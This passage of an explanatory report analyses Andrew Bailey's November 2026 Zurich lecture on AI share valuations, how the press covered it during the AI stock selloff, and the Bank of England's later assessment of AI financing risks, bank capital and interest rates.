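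For an investor who wants 10% a year, a $100 profit is worth $62 today if it arrives in five years and about $47 if it arrives in eight, a quarter less. For an investor who wants 5% a year, the same delay cuts the value by about 14%. Higher bond yields tend to raise the return that investors demand from shares, so the rise in yields during 2026 meant that a delay in profits reduced their present value by more.

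A delay does more harm to a company that has borrowed. Suppose it borrows $62 at 10% against the same future profit and lets the interest build up. After five years it owes $100, the amount it expects to receive. If the money arrives three years late, the debt has grown to $133 and the profit covers only three quarters of it. The lender may also refuse to wait. Neoclouds are much closer to this position than hyperscalers.

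Electricity is an imperfect guide to how long AI will take to raise productivity. Its spread required new power stations, cables and factories, while AI reaches many customers through computers they already own. Electricity companies could also sell power to homes and offices decades before factory productivity took off. Investors in AI similarly need sales more than they need strong national productivity figures, and AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year by late 2026. But businesses will eventually stop paying for AI if it doesn't make them more productive.

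Bailey had already used electricity as an example in AlUla in February, to explain why economic growth might be slow to respond to AI. In Zurich he used it to explain how a technology could work and still disappoint investors. This linked his optimism about AI to his doubts about AI shares much more closely than before.

### Rivals all priced as winners

Bailey also repeated his October warning that "everyone is priced to be a winner", Alencar reported. He again gave the example of Netscape, whose web browser led the market in the 1990s until Microsoft overtook it.

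If investors price each of two rivals as the winner of the same $100 billion market, their combined value of $200 billion must eventually halve. Each price may look reasonable on its own, and the mistake is obvious only when someone adds them up.

Spreading money across an industry protects an investor from choosing the wrong company, but not from paying too much for all of them. An investor who buys all the shares of both companies for $200 billion ends up with $100 billion whichever one wins. If each company had cost $50 billion, reflecting an equal chance of winning, the gain on one would have made up for the loss on the other.

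If the companies share the market instead, the total is still no more than $100 billion, and may be less because competition pushes down prices and profits. The argument is weaker if rivals attract different customers and make the market larger. If the market grew to $150 billion, the companies' combined value would need to fall by only a quarter. Losing to a rival also doesn't always ruin shareholders. For example, AOL, an internet company, agreed in 1998 to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion in shares.

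The warning applies best to companies that sell similar products, such as neoclouds or the developers of AI models. It applies less well to Nvidia, which can sell chips to all of them. It also does not explain why shares in chipmakers and neoclouds fell together on 5 November. Investors that day were worried about how much the industry as a whole would build, and there is little sign that they were distinguishing likely winners from losers.

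### Trust, cyberattacks and testing

The newest part of Bailey's argument linked the safety of AI models to the value of AI companies. He said that if people lost trust in AI, asset values could suffer until authorities and businesses dealt with the causes, EconoTimes reported. On 30 September he had called for governments to test the most advanced models before launch, as Lyon reported, while the FPC had warned separately about share prices.

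A safety failure could reduce or delay AI companies' revenue even if their models kept improving. For example, if criminals used an AI model to break into a large bank, other businesses might postpone buying AI and governments might restrict its use. A failure at one company could also reduce trust in its competitors, including those that had tested their models carefully.

The US elections had just shown that public hostility could reduce the value of AI shares. But voters complained mainly about electricity bills, land and local control, and better tests of AI models would not have lowered those bills. For Bailey's argument about trust to apply to this opposition, the remedy has to include changes to how companies build data centres as well as how they test models.

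Bailey said that advanced AI had made cyberattacks a greater threat, adding to the other dangers to financial stability. He wanted more testing before and after a model's release, and better ways to report, monitor and investigate incidents. He said testing might show that users needed more ways to intervene. "AI will succeed as a tool of humans," he said, arguing that public confidence depended on people being able to step in reliably.

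One problem Bailey described is that testing delays a model's launch, and therefore its revenue. He argued that protecting trust brought companies' commercial success closer to the aims of public policy. That is true of the industry as a whole but less true of a single company, because a company that delays its model bears the full cost while its rivals share the benefit of greater public confidence. A common testing requirement would reduce the temptation to launch first.

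### The use of a warning without a date

Bailey called a possible AI bubble a risk to financial stability, but he did not say that AI shares were in one. Central bankers have long shown similar caution. Euromoney's *We’re forever blowing bubbles* quotes Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the dot-com boom, as saying it was "very difficult to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact".

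An investor could reasonably object that such a warning is useless. The FPC said in October 2025 that the risk of a sharp correction had increased, but a year later the Nasdaq Composite set a record. Anyone who sold technology shares at the first warning missed those gains. A warning with no date or size is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because the Bank can say that the risk remains if shares rise and that it gave notice if they fall.

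The Bank says it gives warnings so that the financial system can withstand a fall whenever one comes. After Bailey's BBC interview in October, The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported that the UK needed to be prepared for such shocks. A lender can work out whether it could survive a 30% fall in technology shares without knowing when a crash will come. A fund can likewise check whether it has enough cash to meet its lenders' demands. Both can act on the results while markets are calm and raising money is cheaper.

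Frenkel made a similar case in Shanghai with a story about firefighters. Their boss finds them playing cards and dismisses them for doing nothing, and then a fire breaks out. He said policymakers had to deal with challenges that had not yet appeared as well as existing ones.

Preparation is more valuable if a rescue would be difficult. Knot told the same conference that when investment funds and other non-bank lenders had run into trouble before, monetary policy had been very loose, so central banks could respond by buying assets. He said repeated supply shocks now made it more likely that inflation would be above target when trouble came, and central banks would have to be more careful about supplying money. They could still act in an emergency. The Bank of England bought gilts in autumn 2022, when UK inflation was about 10%, but it stopped within three weeks, so a fund that relied on such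 help would be taking a large risk.

This answers the objection about timing, but the Bank also has to act on its own warnings. The FPC had lowered its benchmark for bank capital in December 2025 and had since left its main buffer against a boom at 2%. In Zurich, Bailey mostly defended existing protections. He said fading memories of the financial crisis were adding to the pressure to relax the rules. He conceded that Britain's regulations were imperfect, but said post-crisis reforms had helped the system withstand recent shocks.

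A warning about AI shares helps a regulator who wants to keep those rules, which is a reason to examine it closely. The Bank also has more power to act than many of its counterparts. Kohn, a former member of both the FPC and the Fed's leadership, said in Shanghai that the Fed would be blamed for a crisis but lacked the tools to prepare for one. He called the Bank of England's combination of monetary policy, bank supervision and responsibility for the whole financial system very rare. If Bailey thought UK banks needed more protection against an AI crash, the FPC could require it.

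## How the selloff affected the reception of the speech

One newspaper used the fall in technology shares to dramatise its report of Bailey's lecture, but there is little sign that the fall changed which of his points journalists reported. The lecture was about central bank independence, but four early reports from three outlets all put AI in the headline. Two led on the danger from overvalued AI investments and two on AI's benefits to the UK economy. Headlines had been gloomier after Bailey's BBC interview on 1 October, days before the Nasdaq Composite reached its record high.

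### Coverage on 9 and 10 November

City AM, a London business newspaper, published Alencar's report at 18:19 London time, 54 minutes after the Bank released the text. The lecture was due to run until 19:00, so any audience question about the fall probably came too late for the article. Alencar led on the risk that AI would not reward investors quickly enough and that valuations would fall sharply. He mentioned the trillions of dollars that companies had lost in the previous week in the second paragraph, and later linked the selling to the midterm elections.

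The financial news site EconoTimes published two reports that evening, 28 minutes apart. The first, by Miriam Hart, opened with AI's support for UK economic activity and mentioned the valuation risk later in the same sentence. The second, by Celia Rowan, opened with the risk to financial stability and discussed the UK economy in its second paragraph. Neither mentioned the fall in technology shares, although Rowan knew about it, having written two hours earlier about how AI-related shares had moved since the elections.

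The next day Investment Week, a trade magazine for fund managers and financial advisers, published *BoE's Bailey: AI investment already helping UK economy* (2026), which opened with the same point as its headline. The headline was the most cheerful of the four, although the magazine's readers had more reason than most to worry about the previous week's losses. The article's subject labels include productivity growth, public trust and supply shocks, but not valuations or a bubble.

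| Report | Published (London time) | Headline | Led on | Mention of the selloff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alencar, City AM | 9 November, 18:19 | "Bailey warns AI may not 'live up' to market hype" | Late returns and a fall in valuations | Yes, as a backdrop |
| EconoTimes (Hart) | 9 November, 20:20 | "Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity, Flags Valuation Risks" | UK activity | None |
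| EconoTimes (Rowan) | 9 November, 20:48 | "BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability" | Financial stability | None |
| Investment Week | 10 November, 11:55 | "BoE's Bailey: AI investment already helping UK economy" | UK economy | None in the headline or opening sentence |

None of them led on cyberattacks, although both EconoTimes reports covered Bailey's remarks about them.

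Hart and Rowan both covered the speech for EconoTimes on the same evening, with the same market news in the background, but they opened their reports differently. Ordinary differences between writers can therefore produce changes in emphasis as large as any that might be attributed to the fall in shares.

### Did journalists call the speech a response?

Alencar called the lecture Bailey's "intervention" and wrote that it came "against a backdrop" of the losses, but did not say whether one led to the other. EconoTimes did not connect the lecture to the fall in shares.

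There is little evidence connecting the speech to the selloff. SIAF had set the date of the speech by July, and none of the remarks that journalists quoted refers to the previous week.

The fall made one of Bailey's points easy to misread. He said that "the timing may not live up to market expectations", which allows for AI eventually earning everything investors hope. Alencar's opening sentence applied the phrase to AI itself, though it went on to mention the speed of returns. City AM's headline left out timing and replaced "expectations" with "hype", which implies the hopes were foolish. The version of the headline supplied to search engines kept "expectations". A reader who had just watched AI shares fall could take the "hype" headline to mean that the technology had disappointed, although Bailey had said he was optimistic about it.

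### Similar warnings in other market conditions

Alencar also covered Bailey's letter to the G20 on 31 August, five weeks before the Nasdaq's record, which allows a comparison of the same reporter's City AM coverage before and after the fall. The letter dealt with heavy government borrowing and private credit as well as stretched AI valuations, but City AM chose AI for the headline, *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall) of AI*. In November it again picked AI out of a broader text. The paper was therefore interested in Bailey's views on AI before the selloff, and its August headline is at least as alarming as the November one.

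On 30 September, a day before the BBC interview, most attention went to the safety of AI models. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) led with Bailey's call for rigorous testing of the most advanced models and put the $450 billion of AI-related debt second. This choice is unsurprising, since Bailey had published an essay about those models that day.

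After the interview, coverage turned to markets. Dina used Bailey's remark that "not everybody always wins" as a headline and warned of market shocks. The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, had "severe market shocks" in its headline, although Bailey had spoken only of "some shocks" and "some correction". Within hours, the Thai news agency InfoQuest also carried the interview in *ผู้ว่าแบงก์ชาติอังกฤษเตือน AI บูมเสี่ยงกระทบตลาดการเงิน* (2026), with a headline that combined the danger to markets with an assurance of readiness for a shock. Bailey's warnings could therefore get coverage in Pakistan and Thailand, some of it exaggerated, without a crash to draw attention to them.

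Reports were not always gloomy when the market was falling. On 16 October, near the end of a week in which the Nasdaq Composite fell 4.5%, Central Banking led its report of Bailey's latest remarks with UK inflation. The line under the headline described a resilient economy and signs of AI investment. Central Banking writes for people who set interest rates, so it would probably have focused on inflation in any week.

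Another comparison is Bailey's AlUla speech in February, which warned of complacency over technology valuations after a week of turmoil in software shares. It seems to have attracted little press attention, partly because he spoke on a Sunday, in Saudi Arabia, at a conference on emerging economies, and opened with the International Monetary Fund's latest forecasts and the "good news" that the world economy had been resilient. The turmoil was also of a different kind. Investors mostly feared that AI tools would take software companies' customers, and a warning that AI might disappoint doesn't fit well with that fear.

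### Why so few articles cannot prove an effect

The October and November reports can be compared more fairly by what each led on, because every writer had some choice about that. Counting the reports that mentioned a selloff would not help, since journalists writing on 1 October could not have mentioned a fall that came five weeks later.

On that measure, coverage was darker before the fall than after it. All four pieces about the October interview led on the danger to markets: those by Dina, The News International and InfoQuest, and a commentary in the business newsletter The Business Index, *Bank of England Boss Warns AI Markets Have Priced Every Company to Win* (2026). Only two of the four November pieces did. Chance could easily produce this difference. Dividing the eight pieces at random into two groups of four would put only pieces about market danger in the October group in 15 of the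 70 possible divisions, or 21%.

The difference may also come from what Bailey said. In the BBC interview he gave a clear warning about share prices, whereas in the Zurich lecture he gave journalists a choice between good economic news and a financial risk. The outlets also differed, as the November group includes no national newspaper or broadcaster and two of its four reports come from one site.

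A convincing test would need far more material. Suppose half of all reports lead on market danger in calm weeks and three quarters do so after a selloff. A researcher would need about 58 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The reports would also have to come from many different speeches, because reporters covering the same speech read the same text and often read each other's stories. Bailey has not given enough speeches about AI shares after market crashes to make such a test possible.

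Researchers could still learn something from a smaller study of outlets that covered Bailey repeatedly. They would record each headline and opening, judge them without knowing the date, and allow for how much of each speech was about markets. The two City AM articles are a start. They suggest that the fall changed the background a reporter supplied more than the subject the newspaper chose, but a single pair can't rule out some other reason.

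### Trading on 9 November

The Bank of England released the text of the speech at 17:25 London time (12:25 in New York), when US markets had been open for almost three hours. By the time City AM published its report, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq composite indices were both up by more than 2%, although Nvidia had fallen 5% on company news. A 2% rise recovers only about a third of the 5.5% that the Nasdaq Composite lost on 5 November.

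The rebound did not undo the split between shares that had risen since the elections and shares that had fallen. Amazon was up 7% from the vote through Monday, while CoreWeave and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk were down, according to CNBC figures reported by EconoTimes.

No report links a price move to the lecture. A large, lasting drop on its release is unlikely, because Alencar's figures show the indices were still well up almost an hour later. The lecture could still have caused a brief dip or made the rise slightly smaller.

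Even minute-by-minute prices might not reveal a small effect in such an unsettled market. Price movements tend to grow with the square root of time, so if the Nasdaq was typically moving by 2% a day, it would typically move by about 0.55% in half an hour of the six-and-a-half-hour session (2% × √(0.5 ÷ 6.5)). Bailey's speech would have had to move the index by about twice that, or 1.1%, before anyone could confidently separate its effect from ordinary trading.

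A large market reaction to the speech would have been surprising, because share prices respond mainly to news and Bailey gave no new estimate of how overvalued AI companies were or of what the Bank might do about it. His warning on 1 October was more novel, yet the Nasdaq Composite set its record three trading days later. Investors who had ignored that warning had little reason to sell when he repeated it.

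The London Stock Exchange had closed at 16:30, so investors could not respond to the lecture there until it reopened on Tuesday. By then they also had the rest of Monday's trading in New York to consider, which would have made a rise or fall in London even harder to attribute to the lecture.

### Timely, late or overdone?

Investors, economists and politicians seem to have said little in public about the lecture in its first two days. Both EconoTimes reports quote only Bailey. That Monday, the trading firm IG thought technology shares were vulnerable ahead of company results and under closer political scrutiny, while the CNBC presenter Jim Cramer argued that slower growth in data centres could favour Amazon. Neither was responding to Bailey, but their comments give some idea of what investors were discussing.

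Bailey's October interview had drawn a fuller response. The Business Index took it seriously and argued that how companies paid for the AI boom mattered more than whether the technology worked. It warned that a correction could affect British borrowing costs, pensions and small businesses through the $450 billion of AI debt.

Anyone who shared that view had reason to find the Zurich warning timely but incomplete. Bailey's points about late returns and rival companies help an investor assess share prices but are less useful to a lender wondering whether a neocloud can refinance its loans in 2027. The trouble at CoreWeave had made that question more urgent since October.

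Bailey had given much the same warning in October, when prices were near their peak. The November speech could still seem late, since the Nasdaq Composite had already entered a correction, but this is a weak criticism of Bailey and applies better to anyone who first paid attention in November. His October timing looks good only because shares then fell.

People who thought the warning was overdone could point to Monday's rebound and to the earlier recoveries Dan Greenhaus had cited in October. But a one-day rebound is weak evidence either way, because sharp rises are common both during long market declines and at the end of short ones.

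Alencar wrote that the selloff had led to suggestions that the AI bubble was bursting. EconoTimes pointed out in both its reports that Bailey had not said there was a bubble, and his caution makes the charge that he exaggerated hard to sustain.

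## Markets and the Bank of England from 10 November to early December

The rebound of 9 November did not last, and the next large fall began with Nvidia. By 11 November its shares had suffered their worst five days in four years, according to *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026). Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang; a news report described billions of dollars' worth of its chips reaching China; and US inflation figures were high. Of these, only inflation had much to do with the cost of building data centres, because it made higher interest rates more likely.

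Nvidia's results, due on 17 November, did not stop the decline. Quarterly revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). This is strong evidence that customers were still buying chips in the autumn, but weaker evidence about demand in 2028 or how many customers were paying with borrowed money. On 17 November, Nvidia and other AI companies led widespread losses, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026).

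Nvidia's shares fell 14% on Friday 20 November after reports that the US markets regulator was examining the company's accounting. It was their sixth daily loss in a row and left them more than 40% below their 6 October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, almost as much as on 5 November, to 22,617.73, and the S&P 500 and the Dow both entered corrections. All three indices had their worst week since April 2025.

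AMD, Micron and Broadcom each fell by more than 10% that day, although the reported inquiry was into Nvidia alone. AMD might even have expected to win customers because of Nvidia's troubles. Investors may have feared that Nvidia's accounts overstated demand for the whole industry's chips. Some of the selling was probably forced, since the Bank of England later found that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified the market's moves. But shares in Walmart and in makers of household staples rose slightly.

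### A partial recovery, then OpenAI

By 1 December the Nasdaq Composite was back at 24,800.05, 9.6% above its close on 20 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AMD gained 8.4% that day after the driverless-car company Waymo chose its processors. Luke Lango, a technology analyst, thought sellers were "running out of ammunition". The next day the index slipped to 24,689.01 as investors moved money into health care, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

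On 4 December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,186, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, and Lango called the report "arguably the worst news we've seen since the sell-off started". Nvidia faced separate problems that day because it had reportedly delayed its mandatory quarterly filing with the US regulator, and lawmakers had just questioned Huang about its chips reaching China. An hour before the close, Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the week's gains as lost, but Kiplinger's closing figures show that all three main indexes ended the week higher.

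The Nasdaq Composite finished 6.9% above its 20 November close. A gain of that size would reverse a fall of about 6.5%. The Dow, which holds fewer AI shares, lost roughly 7% between 5 and 20 November, judging by its reported daily moves, and the Nasdaq probably lost more. The Nasdaq was therefore probably still somewhat below its 5 November close a month later.

Nvidia's shares fell further, and by 28 November they were down 26% for the month. They lost 12% of their value on 4 and 5 November, and about 16% of what was left on the month's other trading days. They fell another 7.8% on 4 December.

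The table compares closing figures for the three worst days. It combines the figures already given for 5 November with others from Xinhua, Kiplinger and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| | 5 November | 20 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main news | US midterm results | Reported inquiry into Nvidia's accounts | OpenAI's flat revenue |
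| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −9.8% | −12.0% | −12.2% |
| Nebius (neocloud) | −15% (intraday) | – | −11.5% |
| Oracle (cloud company) | – | – | −9.5% |
| AMD (chips) | −17.3% | over −10% | −8.0% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −9.3% | −14.0% | −7.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −5.3% | −2.4% |
| Dow | −3.4% | −1.9% | −0.8% |

On 5 November CoreWeave fell less than twice as far as the Nasdaq Composite, and AMD fell much further than CoreWeave. On 4 December CoreWeave fell five times as far as the index and further than any chipmaker in the table. This change makes sense given the news. In November voters had threatened to block new data centres, which hurts equipment suppliers. The December news was of weak revenue at OpenAI, which threatens companies that have already borrowed to build for it.

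### What OpenAI's figures mean for its landlords

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On that measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received.

Losses on that scale are easier to finance while revenue grows quickly. At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Brussels Times reported that this was nearly 20% below the company's own target. OpenAI responded that it is "rapidly growing", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

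Both descriptions can be accurate because they cover different periods. A company whose revenue triples in a year grows by about 9.6% a month. At that rate, OpenAI would have gone from $50 billion to $60 billion in two more months, close to the target of roughly $62 billion that the shortfall implies. So the company seems to have planned for growth near its past rate and then barely grown for two months. Two months is a short time, and a few large contracts signed in December could change this assessment.

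Lango thought customers were probably moving to other AI companies rather than giving up on AI, since Anthropic's revenue was still growing healthily. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 4.1% on a day when most AI shares fell. Such a shift matters little to an investor who owns shares across the industry, but it matters a great deal to a lender whose data centre is let to OpenAI, because the lender relies on OpenAI's rent.

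Oracle has a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI. Even if OpenAI spread the payments evenly over ten years, it would owe Oracle $30 billion a year, or 60% of its current revenue. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% within one day's trading in Tokyo, the Associated Press reported.

### How much the boom adds to the US economy

On 9 November, the day Bailey spoke in Zurich, the economist Jason Furman published *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimated that data-centre building had so far added only about 0.3% to US gross domestic product, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the total to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

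0.3% of the American economy is roughly $100 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers alone expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, though some of that pays for sites abroad. American spending on imported chips adds to output in Taiwan and South Korea, so Furman's low figure is consistent with the Bank of England's view that AI investment has supported growth worldwide.

Half of Furman's total comes from share prices, presumably because people who feel richer spend more. That half could disappear even if no data centres were cancelled. If the selloff had reversed all of it, US output would be about 0.3% lower than otherwise, well short of a recession. Neither Furman's estimate nor OpenAI's accounts show much sign yet of the productivity gains that would eventually have to pay for the data centres.

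### Credit after the fall

Government bond yields rose over the month, which made new borrowing more expensive. The ten-year US yield closed at 4.84% on 5 November and was 5.08% on 2 December. It fell to 5.01% on 4 December after a report that the United States had lost 6,000 jobs in November. The overall rise of 0.17 percentage points adds about $1.4 million a year to a developer's interest on an $800 million loan. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate by another quarter of a percentage point at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

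This is a minor burden compared with the extra five percentage points that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding by October. Spreads would show whether credit tightened for AI companies in particular, but the best broad figures, from the Bank of England, measure how much they borrowed. On 26 November the Bank estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the industry was borrowing more than the UK government. These figures don't show whether credit tightened after the fall, because the annual total includes the earlier months when borrowing was easier, and a company may sell many bonds either because lenders offer good terms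 or because it has run out of cash.

The Bank also estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments totalled more than $4 trillion, equal to over five years of the four largest companies' capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. The commitments include leases, promises to buy computing and guarantees of other companies' debts. Many require payment only if another party can't pay. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's figures led some investors to lower their expectations.

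Share prices can warn of funding problems at neoclouds such as CoreWeave without showing how severe they are. CoreWeave said on 10 November that it would avoid expensive unsecured debt and rely partly on customers paying in advance. OpenAI is one of its main customers, and a customer that misses its revenue targets has less cash to pay early. A 12% fall in CoreWeave's shares could reflect this risk even if no lender had changed its terms.

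Equity investors were still willing to fund an AI company with fast-growing revenue, though that did not mean they would fund the companies building its data centres. Anthropic completed its listing in the middle of the November sell-off, a few weeks after the neocloud Firmus and the developer SB Energy had postponed theirs. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day, to about $89, and lost much of their first-day gain.

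### Limits on building

The governors who had promised to pause data-centre construction had not yet taken office, so November's share prices reflected what investors expected them to do. SpaceX was apparently still making plans for a data centre in Texas. Xinhua reported on 1 December that shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose by more than 18% on reports that SpaceX would use them to power the site. Fuel cells generate electricity on site, so developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they don't help if the state refuses a permit.

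The Washington hearings that moved AI shares in early December were about exports. José Torres, an economist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, told Kiplinger that worries about tougher export controls had "buried Nvidia shares". Such controls would reduce Nvidia's chip sales abroad, as a construction pause would at home. An investor who feared both had reason to sell Nvidia even if credit was plentiful.

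### The Bank's report of 26 November

The FPC met on 19 November, the day before the Nasdaq's second fall of more than 5%, and published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report a week later. In the report's overall summary, the Bank of England described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn, but did not single out 5 November. It attributed the volatility to uncertainty about the pace of data-centre development and about how much of the investment would turn into earnings. The first of these could cover permits, power and loans, so the Bank did not settle how much of the selloff was political.

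The FPC judged that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves, but that spillovers between markets were limited and the UK financial system had been resilient. Gilts traded normally, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed within its usual range. Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts had fallen somewhat since July, though their overall borrowing remained high.

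The fall tested the Bank's fear that losses on shares would force funds to sell government bonds at the same time. On 20 November investors instead bought US Treasuries for safety, and the ten-year yield fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points during the day. The Bank's market contacts said that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had helped to push up French yields, but the Bank found that fiscal and political worries also contributed, and little of the trouble spread to gilts. The mechanism therefore exists, and although a fall in AI shares of this size did not trigger it in Britain, the Bank warned that a more severe shock still could.

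The Bank was more worried about how AI companies raise money, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier helps to pay for its own sales. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker records $1 billion of revenue even though no outside buyer has paid for AI. If the customer then fails, the chipmaker loses both the sale and the investment. The Bank thought such links made it increasingly likely that stress in one place would spread.

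The Bank of England still considered share prices high on some measures after the fall, and dependent on technology companies earning the profits that investors expected, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

### UK banks, funds and households

Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the FPC described UK banks as well capitalised, with few loans going bad. Between July and September, banks lent UK households and businesses 9% more than in the same months of 2025. The FPC's description suggests that banks had not suffered large losses on AI loans, but this evidence is early, because the lending figure stops in September and a loan usually goes bad months after the borrower's shares fall. Banks' figures also exclude British pension funds and insurers, which made paper losses on any US technology shares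 they held through the fall.

The Bank also went ahead with lower capital requirements. Its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, will consult on reducing the capital major banks must hold against domestic lending, to bring requirements into line with the 13% benchmark the FPC set a year earlier. The FPC left its countercyclical buffer at 2% and said cutting requirements "much further would risk financial instability".

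As in December 2025, the Bank was relaxing a safeguard for banks while warning of greater risks. UK banks may be strong enough to cope with the change, but their capital does little to protect the market from forced selling by a hedge fund.

The Bank had reportedly been considering an AI shock for its next system-wide stress test. In late November it made resilience to worsening sentiment about AI a supervisory priority, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a brief Chinese-language report. Supervisors can pursue this priority by questioning firms individually, so it doesn't commit the Bank to testing how firms would behave together.

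Interest rates were a bigger problem for most British households than the fall in technology shares. The Bank expected about 6.5 million households to face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, typically by £100 a month, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. In December 2025 it had expected 3.9 million to refinance at higher rates by 2028. The Bank attributed the rise in UK yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, which energy prices and resilient growth had pushed up. AI shares had little to do with it, though the Bank thought AI companies' demand for capital might be raising real interest rates around the world.

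### Breeden's speech and the limits on a rescue

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech titled "Sparks catching and damp squibs: where could we be really wrong?" to the Society of Professional Economists on 1 December. Only her comments on interest rates made news. The Bank had raised its main rate from 3.75% to 4% in November, its first increase since 2023, and Breeden said a further rise was "in play but not assured", according to EconoTimes' *Breeden Says Next Bank of England Rate Hike Is Possible, Not Assured* (2026). The article reports no remark by her about AI or the selloff.

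Her remarks on interest rates still matter to anyone hoping the Bank would respond to an AI crash with a cut. UK inflation was 3.6% in October and on course to exceed 4%, against a target of 2%. A neocloud's loan due in 2027 could mature before the Bank felt able to cut.
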